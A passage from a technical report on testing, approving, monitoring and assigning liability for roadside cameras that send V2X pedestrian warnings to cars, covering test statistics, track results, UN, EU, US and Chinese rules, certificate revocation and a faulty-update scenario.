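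For the roadside camera, demonstrating the earlier limit of one dangerous false action in 100 million passes would take 300 million passes without such an action. With 5,000 equipped cars a day, that would take 164 years at one junction. Capping the braking at 3.5 m/s² makes testing feasible because a false slowdown in one pass in 1,000 is then acceptable. About 3,000 independent passes without a false slowdown would support that figure.

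### What simulation can add

Millions of simulated hours count as evidence only if the simulated camera, radio, brakes and people behave like real ones in the ways that affect the result. In the LAST-V2X radio model, one assumption had a large effect. When Wu and colleagues reduced the signal loss through buildings from 5 to 1 dB per metre, the share of one town's roads within radio range rose from 47.7% to 95.8%. Multiplying or dividing the transmitter's power by ten changed that share by less than four percentage points. A tester should therefore measure the signal behind real buildings before trusting simulated losses.

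The best way to check the simulator is to repeat some track tests in it and compare when the detector finds the pedestrian, how old the message is and where the car stops. Agreement in clear daylight doesn't validate the simulator for rain at night. Testers can also combine real and virtual parts in one test. *Beyond Line of Sight* explores such hybrid tests for a roundabout, using virtual connected vehicles, but it focuses on perception quality, not crashes.

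Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Suppose the combination of delay and camera tilt occurs in one pass in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated passes, it would probably never appear. If a tester instead runs 1,000 passes that all have it, and 50 end in a collision, the estimated contribution to the real risk is

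50/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 collision in 200,000 passes

This estimate assumes that the combination occurs in one pass in 10,000. If it occurs in one in 1,000, the risk is ten times higher. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous condition that the tester never samples, however common it is.

Scenario coverage works from a list of situations, such as combinations of speed, light, pedestrian type and obstruction type. It helps prevent obvious gaps, but a test that covers the whole list may still miss much of what happens in the street. Crash records make the list more realistic. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) simulated V2X braking in crashes from GIDAS, a German accident database whose case weights allow national estimates. These records can show which past crashes V2X might have prevented, but not the new ones that false braking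 might cause.

### Track and road results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent public test of roadside perception used a closed intersection run by the US highway agency. Researchers recorded 1,318 runs with cameras, thermal cameras, radar and lidar, using dummies in the high-risk scenes. *Insights from the U.S. DOT Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B* (Scarano, Silverstein and colleagues, 2025) reports how competing teams' software performed on the test runs. Mean detection precision was 0.55 and the best was 0.79, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds than the usual 0.5. Precision was 0.67 for adults but only 0.29 for the child dummy. The difference between day and night was much smaller, with precision falling from 0.54 to 0.50.

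The teams also predicted where everyone would move in the next five seconds. The average error for the child was 2.5 m, about twice the limit in the pedestrian example, though that limit applies to predictions only half as far ahead.

Predicting conflicts proved harder still. A run counted as a conflict if the time to collision fell to 1.5 s or less. The teams' F2 scores, which weight missed conflicts more heavily than false alarms, averaged 0.47, and the best was 0.67. These scores are poor, because 41 of the 185 test runs were conflicts and a program that always predicted a conflict would have scored 0.59. A program could score 0.67 by finding every conflict but raising false alarms in about 100 of the 144 harmless runs. In the teams' defence, their data stopped before the potential conflict, whereas a working system would keep receiving new images.

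U.S. DOT's *Intersection Safety Systems (ISS)* (2026), a presentation of the results, lists further limits. The test covered one intersection, no system ran in real time, and the dummies couldn't reproduce the full range of human movement. The competition didn't test warnings or any other response to a predicted conflict.

A test at truck maker Scania's track more closely resembled the pedestrian service. In *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric*, Narri, Glunt and colleagues (2025) hid a pedestrian from an approaching truck behind a parked van. A roadside camera on a 7 m pole and a second truck could both see the pedestrian. In the published snapshots, the approaching truck had the camera's report 19.7 s into the recording and its own detection at 23.1 s. That lead of about three seconds is far longer than the half second or so that automatic braking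 needs to respond.

The test also showed that real sensors give conflicting readings. In a similar scene, the areas where two sources placed the pedestrian overlapped by less than half. The team's software keeps both areas and gives each a confidence value based on how well new measurements fit the previous estimate. A tilted camera would probably still get a high confidence value because its error is constant. The team recorded the real messages and replayed them to a simulated truck, so no real truck braked in response.

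*CoInfra* (2025) measured how completely an automated shuttle's data covered safety-critical moments at a real roundabout. In the hardest scenarios, coverage was 33 to 46% with the shuttle's own sensors and 86 to 100% with roadside sensors added. In one case, the roadside sensors detected a pedestrian whom a light pole and signs hid from the shuttle. These results are good evidence that roadside sensors fill gaps in what a vehicle can detect on a real road. Like the other two tests, this one measured information rather than collisions, so there is still no public evidence that a real car brakes in response to a real roadside report.

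### A test plan for the roadside camera

The plan below covers cars travelling at up to 50 km/h that slow at no more than 3.5 m/s² until their own sensors confirm the pedestrian. The pass criteria are proposals based on the crash geometry and safety case described earlier.

| Stage | Test | Pass criterion | Sign of a misleading pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Stage hidden pedestrians at the junction in all permitted conditions | In each major group, 29 different people without a miss; position and delay errors together below 1.2 m | The score counts images instead of people |
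| Link | Drive past with vans and buses in the way and a busy radio channel | In 300 passes, the first report arrives within 0.38 s of the image | The result is an average delay, or the street was empty |
| Receiver | Feed faulty messages to the car's real computer | The car never exceeds the braking cap or speeds up because of a message | Both ends share one clock, so clock errors can't occur |
| Closed loop | Simulate paired runs with traffic behind | No front or rear collision that the car with true information avoids | Faults end before the car decides, or both cars crash |
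| Track | Use a real car, a dummy behind a van and a soft target following behind | No contact in any run; the simulator predicts each stopping point within 1 m | The dummy is always an adult in daylight |
| Road trial, control disabled | Record what the car would have done | On every day, at most one pass in 1,000 would have caused a false slowdown | Nobody compares the records with independent video |

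If the camera records the pedestrian when the car is 30 m away, and the car's own camera detects them a second later, the car stops in time only if the report arrives within about 0.38 s. This limit is stricter than the earlier 0.67 s, which assumed full braking on the message alone, because a car that slows gently gains less from each moment of warning. The detector and radio normally take 0.2 s, so the service can lose one message but not two in a row.

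A link test should add delay until the service fails, so that the operator learns how much margin is left. Tests that add only a short delay are easy to pass. In *CADET* (2026), a test platform for connected vehicles, a roadside camera gave a car at 20 mph enough time to brake for a hidden pedestrian even with an extra 30 ms of network delay, but the car travels only 27 cm in that time.

In the closed-loop stage, the tester should include both accidental errors and deliberate manipulation, and search for the worst timing, as LAST-V2X does. The tester should also review separately any runs in which both cars crash. These crashes aren't counted as message failures, but they may show that the car drives too fast for the street even with perfect information.

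In the road trial, the car receives real messages and its software decides whether to slow down, but the decision goes to a recorder instead of the brakes. This safely measures how often false reports occur over months of changing weather, traffic and roadworks. It can't show much about missed pedestrians because dangerous encounters are too rare at one junction. The staged tests have to provide that evidence. Only the first decision in each encounter is reliable, since a car that had really slowed down would have reached the crossing later and at a different speed.

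The trial can also help with the weakest part of the safety case, the harm from unnecessary slowdowns. If a rear-facing radar records the gap to the car behind at each false decision, engineers can calculate how quickly the driver behind would have had to react. They would still need to test real braking, first on a track and then at a low limit on the road, to find out how drivers actually react.

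## Approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Once the roadside camera has passed its tests, someone has to permit cars to act on its messages. An authority approves the car, or the carmaker certifies it, but most places don't require anyone to approve the camera as a source of safety information.

### Who approves what

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before its maker may sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. These are the main rules as of December 2026.

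| Rule | In force | A wrong message from outside the car | The roadside unit or cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | January 2021 | Covers deliberate false messages | Only through the carmaker's duties |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | January 2021 | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | January 2021 | No specific requirement | Not covered |
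| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Part of the safety case if the car relies on messages | No approval of its own |
| EU AI Act, rules for infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Possibly, through the detector | Possibly "high-risk" |
| US vehicle safety law | 1966 | Only as a possible defect in the car | No federal safety standard |
| Chinese standards GB 44495, 44496 and 44497 | 1 January 2026 for new types | The car must check certificates | Not covered |

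Regulation 155 comes closest to describing the problem. It lists malicious V2X messages as a threat and calls for the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered. A signature check does this, but can't detect false content from an authorised sender. The carmaker must also manage risks from its suppliers and service providers. This duty covers a cloud company under contract, but a city that broadcasts to every passing car usually has no contract with the carmaker. The carmaker must also report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

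Under Regulation 156, a carmaker must check whether a software update affects an approved function and, if so, have the approval extended. If a city retrains its detector, the car's software stays the same, so the regulation requires nothing, even though the car may now brake in different places. Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but not the V2X message that may have caused it.

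Systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises have their own UN rules. UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle regulations, dates these rules to 22 September 2024. The rules include monitoring of the systems in operation, but the driver stays responsible.

### The new rules for automated driving

UN News (2026) reported the adoption of common rules for automated driving in June, but countries can still object to the version used for type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified them of this version, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries disagree. A parallel global regulation serves countries such as the United States that don't use type approval.

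Both texts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft therefore sets no maximum rate of false braking.

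A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would let makers include outside information in their system description if they use it to meet the requirements. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers a car that brakes for false reports, but the authority has no specific test for such reports, though a later version could add one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party responsible for the rules has asked for three more years for its expert group to address remaining items.

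*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Neither these rules nor the UN rules for automated driving apply to the two running examples while a human drives.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts vehicles in Section B of Annex I, a group of products with their own safety laws, as shown in the annexes reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Only the provisions named in Article 2(2) apply to that group, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains for machinery. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

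Sources disagree on the date for vehicle safety components. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, gives August 2028. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, limits that date to Section A, which doesn't include type-approved cars, so ERTICO's date looks wrong for them.

The camera may be high-risk under Annex III, which lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that merely inform or support. But the Commission's examples of safety components include a traffic control system that communicates with road users, because its failure could cause accidents. They exclude an analytics platform that only provides insights.

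A camera whose messages make cars brake seems closer to the control system, while one whose messages only display an icon seems closer to the analytics platform. The supplier's intended purpose matters under the Act, so a supplier could try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its camera as informational. A carmaker should read that description before letting its cars brake in response to the camera's messages.

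If the camera is high-risk, its supplier must manage risks, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The supplier would assess its own compliance, without an outside body. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city's existing camera could therefore operate for more than three years without these obligations.

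Other EU law covers only part of the gap. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of connected products such as roadside units have had to report exploited security flaws since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements follow in December 2027. These rules cover security but not detection errors, such as mistaking a bin for a person. In *The implementation model and deployment requirements of the C-ITS system in Finland*, Majala, Kilpiö and colleagues (2025) found no binding legislation on how to implement or manage V2X services. An earlier EU proposal never took effect. They also found that commercial central stations, the servers that would issue messages nationally, didn't yet fully meet the EU's security and certificate policies.

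### The United States and China

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, but none of those standards requires V2X or limits how a car responds to V2X messages. The road-safety agency NHTSA can still order a recall if a car's response to bad messages amounts to a safety defect. No comparable federal standard covers roadside cameras, so the city or state that buys them has to set the requirements in its contract.

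In January, NHTSA requested comments on the global rules through its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the UN forum establishes such a regulation, the United States is expected to start its own process, but it can decline to adopt the rules and explain why. In July, NHTSA opened a consultation on guidance about safety cases and data monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs lists the consultation as open until 31 July 2027.

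China's three mandatory standards cover vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and data recording for automated driving. The cybersecurity standard requires a car to check the certificates of stations that communicate with it directly, which leaves the same gap as Regulation 155. China is also preparing a rule for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

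### Monitoring after release

After a disputed stop, an investigator needs to know what the car received, what its own sensors detected and what it did. The car should store the complete signed message with its arrival time, its own list of detected objects, the braking request, the gap to the car behind and the software versions. The signature makes this log stronger evidence, because anyone with the certificates can check that the roadside unit sent the message.

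Storing every message a car receives is impractical. At 1,000 messages a second and 400 bytes each, they add up to 1.4 GB an hour, but the messages from the 30 seconds around a decision to brake take up only 12 MB. The draft global regulation requires automated vehicles to record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it retrievable, according to Sidley. For a human-driven car that slows in response to a camera's report, the carmaker itself has to decide to keep such a log.

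The carmaker can also use the log to count errors. If the reported place comes into view a second later and is empty, the car records a possible false report. The pedestrian may have stepped back behind the van, so the city should check a sample against video. If the car's own camera detects someone emerging from an area that the roadside unit had marked as visible and empty, the car records a miss. A near miss could be any encounter where the time to collision falls to 1.5 s or less, in front or behind. The carmaker needs to divide all these counts by the number of passes, because otherwise a detector on a busier road would look worse.

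The street can also change while the software stays the same. A new bus shelter may block the view, or a lorry may knock the pole. The operator can check the camera's position cheaply against the positions that passing cars broadcast. If each car's position has a random error of 1.5 m, the average over 100 cars has an error of about 0.15 m. Reflections from buildings shift all the cars' reported positions in the same direction, so the operator should compare this month's average difference between camera and broadcast positions with last month's. A camera tilt that shifts the measured positions of distant pedestrians by 1 m would then be obvious.

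After retraining, the supplier should run the old and new detectors on the same recorded scenes and examine each person the old one found but the new one missed. It should then run both versions side by side at a junction, without broadcasting the new version's results, through at least one sunny day, one wet day and one night. The unit needs to keep the old version installed so that an operator can switch back remotely.

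Legal reporting duties mostly begin after someone has been harmed or a manufacturer has identified a defect. The AI Act will give suppliers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. US carmakers have five working days to notify NHTSA once they determine that a safety defect exists. The June 2025 version of NHTSA's separate crash-reporting order covered automated driving and systems that both steer and control speed, so it did not cover a car that only brakes in response to V2X messages. Near misses often trigger no reporting duty, so a carmaker and a city should agree to share reports of them.

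### Misbehaviour reports and revocation

A car that receives an implausible message can send a misbehaviour report to a central authority, with the message as evidence. The authority compares reports from several cars. If it decides that the sender is faulty or dishonest, it can withdraw the sender's right to take part.

The American design uses a revocation list, and receivers that have downloaded it ignore any sender on it. The European certificate policy of 2018 has no such list for the short-lived certificates that sign V2X messages. The authority refuses to issue new ones, but the sender can keep signing messages until its supply runs out. Each certificate lasts at most a week, but a sender may hold a three-month supply.

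Neither method can prevent the first crash. Revocation protects only later drivers, so the first one depends on the braking cap. In the earlier calculation for the hard-braking warning, the two cars collide 6 s after the false message. Even if a car could report the message immediately, the authority decided within a minute, and every car fetched a new list once an hour, revocation would take about half an hour on average to reach a receiver. In practice the authority should also wait for several reports, because detectors raise false alarms and an attacker could file false reports to exclude an honest sender.

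Revocation can also remove useful information. If one roadside unit broadcasts messages about both traffic-light states and pedestrians, revoking its certificates stops both. An authority could instead issue new certificates that permit only the traffic-light messages.

### Pseudonyms and accountability

Cars change their certificates so that nobody can track a driver by radio, but this also makes a faulty car harder to identify. Suppose the authority acts after five reports about one certificate, and a car with a faulty brake sensor changes certificates after every two false warnings. If each warning produces one report, the car never reaches the threshold. An attacker could also use one transmitter to pose as several cars that confirm one another's warnings, because the 2018 European policy lets a car hold up to 100 certificates that are valid at the same time.

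The American design divides the information needed to link certificates among separate organisations, so the misbehaviour authority needs their help to find out whether two certificates belong to the same car. When it revokes a car, it publishes a value that lets receivers recognise all of that car's later certificates. Anyone who records messages can use this value to track the car from that point on, but not to trace its earlier journeys. This seems a reasonable compromise when the driver is dishonest, but less so when the car has a broken sensor.

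Majala and colleagues found the legal grounds for processing personal data in these services unclear. They suggest starting with infrastructure-to-vehicle messages that contain no personal data. This suits the roadside camera, which has no driver whose privacy needs protecting and can keep a permanent identity, so the authority can link every complaint about it. However, the video that a city needs to check the detector shows people, so the city has to limit who can watch the video and how long to store it.

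### When an update turns shadows into pedestrians

Suppose a supplier retrains its detector to find more people at dusk and installs the new version overnight at 40 junctions. The test images came mostly from cloudy days. On the next clear morning, the low sun casts long shadows across the kerbs, and the detector mistakes some of them for pedestrians. The messages sent to cars have valid signatures, current timestamps and plausible speeds. About 300 equipped cars an hour pass each junction, and one in 20 slows for a shadow.

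The first sign is probably a jump in the number of pedestrians compared with the same hour on earlier days. The city will notice the jump only if someone has set an alarm for it, and otherwise may first learn of the problem through complaints from drivers.

The carmaker can detect the problem from its cars' logs if the cars upload them promptly. At the permitted rate of one false slowdown in 1,000 passes, a junction should have 0.3 an hour, but now it has 15. An alarm triggered by four false slowdowns within an hour would sound after about 16 minutes. In normal operation, it would sound by chance about once every six days across all 40 junctions, assuming 16 busy hours a day. This works poorly with today's small fleets. If only 50 equipped cars a day pass a junction, four false slowdowns take about 26 hours of traffic, which is longer than the sun stays low, so the carmaker would have to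 combine data from all the junctions that received the update.

Several organisations could then act. The times below are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Who | What they can do | Time | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving car | Keep braking below the cap | Immediate | Still slows for each shadow |
| City | Stop the pedestrian messages or restore the old version | Minutes | Needs someone on duty with remote access |
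| Carmaker | Remove the cameras from its list of approved senders | Minutes to hours | Protects only its own cars |
| Supplier | Withdraw the update everywhere | Hours | May first want to reproduce the fault |
| Certificate authority | Revoke the units or refuse new certificates | Hours to three months | May also stop correct messages |
| Safety regulator | Order a correction or recall | Weeks or longer | May have no power over the camera |

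The city is best placed to act, so its contract with the supplier should let it restore the old version without the supplier's permission. When the city stops the messages, the unit should broadcast that pedestrian detection is unavailable, so that cars do not interpret the absence of messages as the absence of pedestrians.

Across the 40 junctions, cars make 600 unnecessary slowdowns an hour. The earlier safety case set a limit of one injury per 11,000 slowdowns. At that rate, the chance of an injury over a three-hour morning is about 16%. Stopping the messages within half an hour reduces it to about 3%. Installing the update at one junction first would have limited the slowdowns to 15 an hour.

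### Who pays for a crash

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a crash caused by a V2X message, so lawyers have to reason from general law and similar cases. If a car slows for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the rear driver's insurer will often pay first, because drivers must keep a safe distance. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the carmaker, the detector's supplier or the city.

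The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the supplier of the detector can be liable for a defective update. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's maker authorises or consents to the connection. The directive gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system. A carmaker that builds a cloud hazard service into its cars is therefore likely to be liable for defects in that service.

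It is less clear how the directive applies to the roadside camera. A carmaker's list of approved cameras is evidence that the carmaker consented to rely on them. The city isn't normally a manufacturer under the directive, though it could become one by substantially modifying the detector. Otherwise, its liability depends on national law on public bodies.

Faulty traffic lights are the closest precedent. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held an authority liable under the law of North Rhine-Westphalia, without proof of negligence, for lights that had shown green to crossing traffic at the same time. A roadside unit that broadcasts a false green light would be very similar. A false report of a pedestrian is less similar, because it only supplies information, whereas a traffic light gives an order.

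In the United States, a driver's mistake doesn't necessarily protect the carmaker. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system and had looked away from the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Claims against American cities are harder, because many states protect public bodies from lawsuits over design decisions. In China, Shenzhen's 2022 rules let a driver or owner who has paid compensation recover it from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the crash.

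A false hard-braking warning comes from a private car whose owner could hardly have known that a sensor was faulty. The claim would more likely be against the car's maker, if anyone can identify the car behind the pseudonym.

The injured person rarely has access to the logs. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies must then divide the cost. The city and the carmaker should therefore agree before launch which logs each will keep, for how long, and who pays if a detector update causes a crash.
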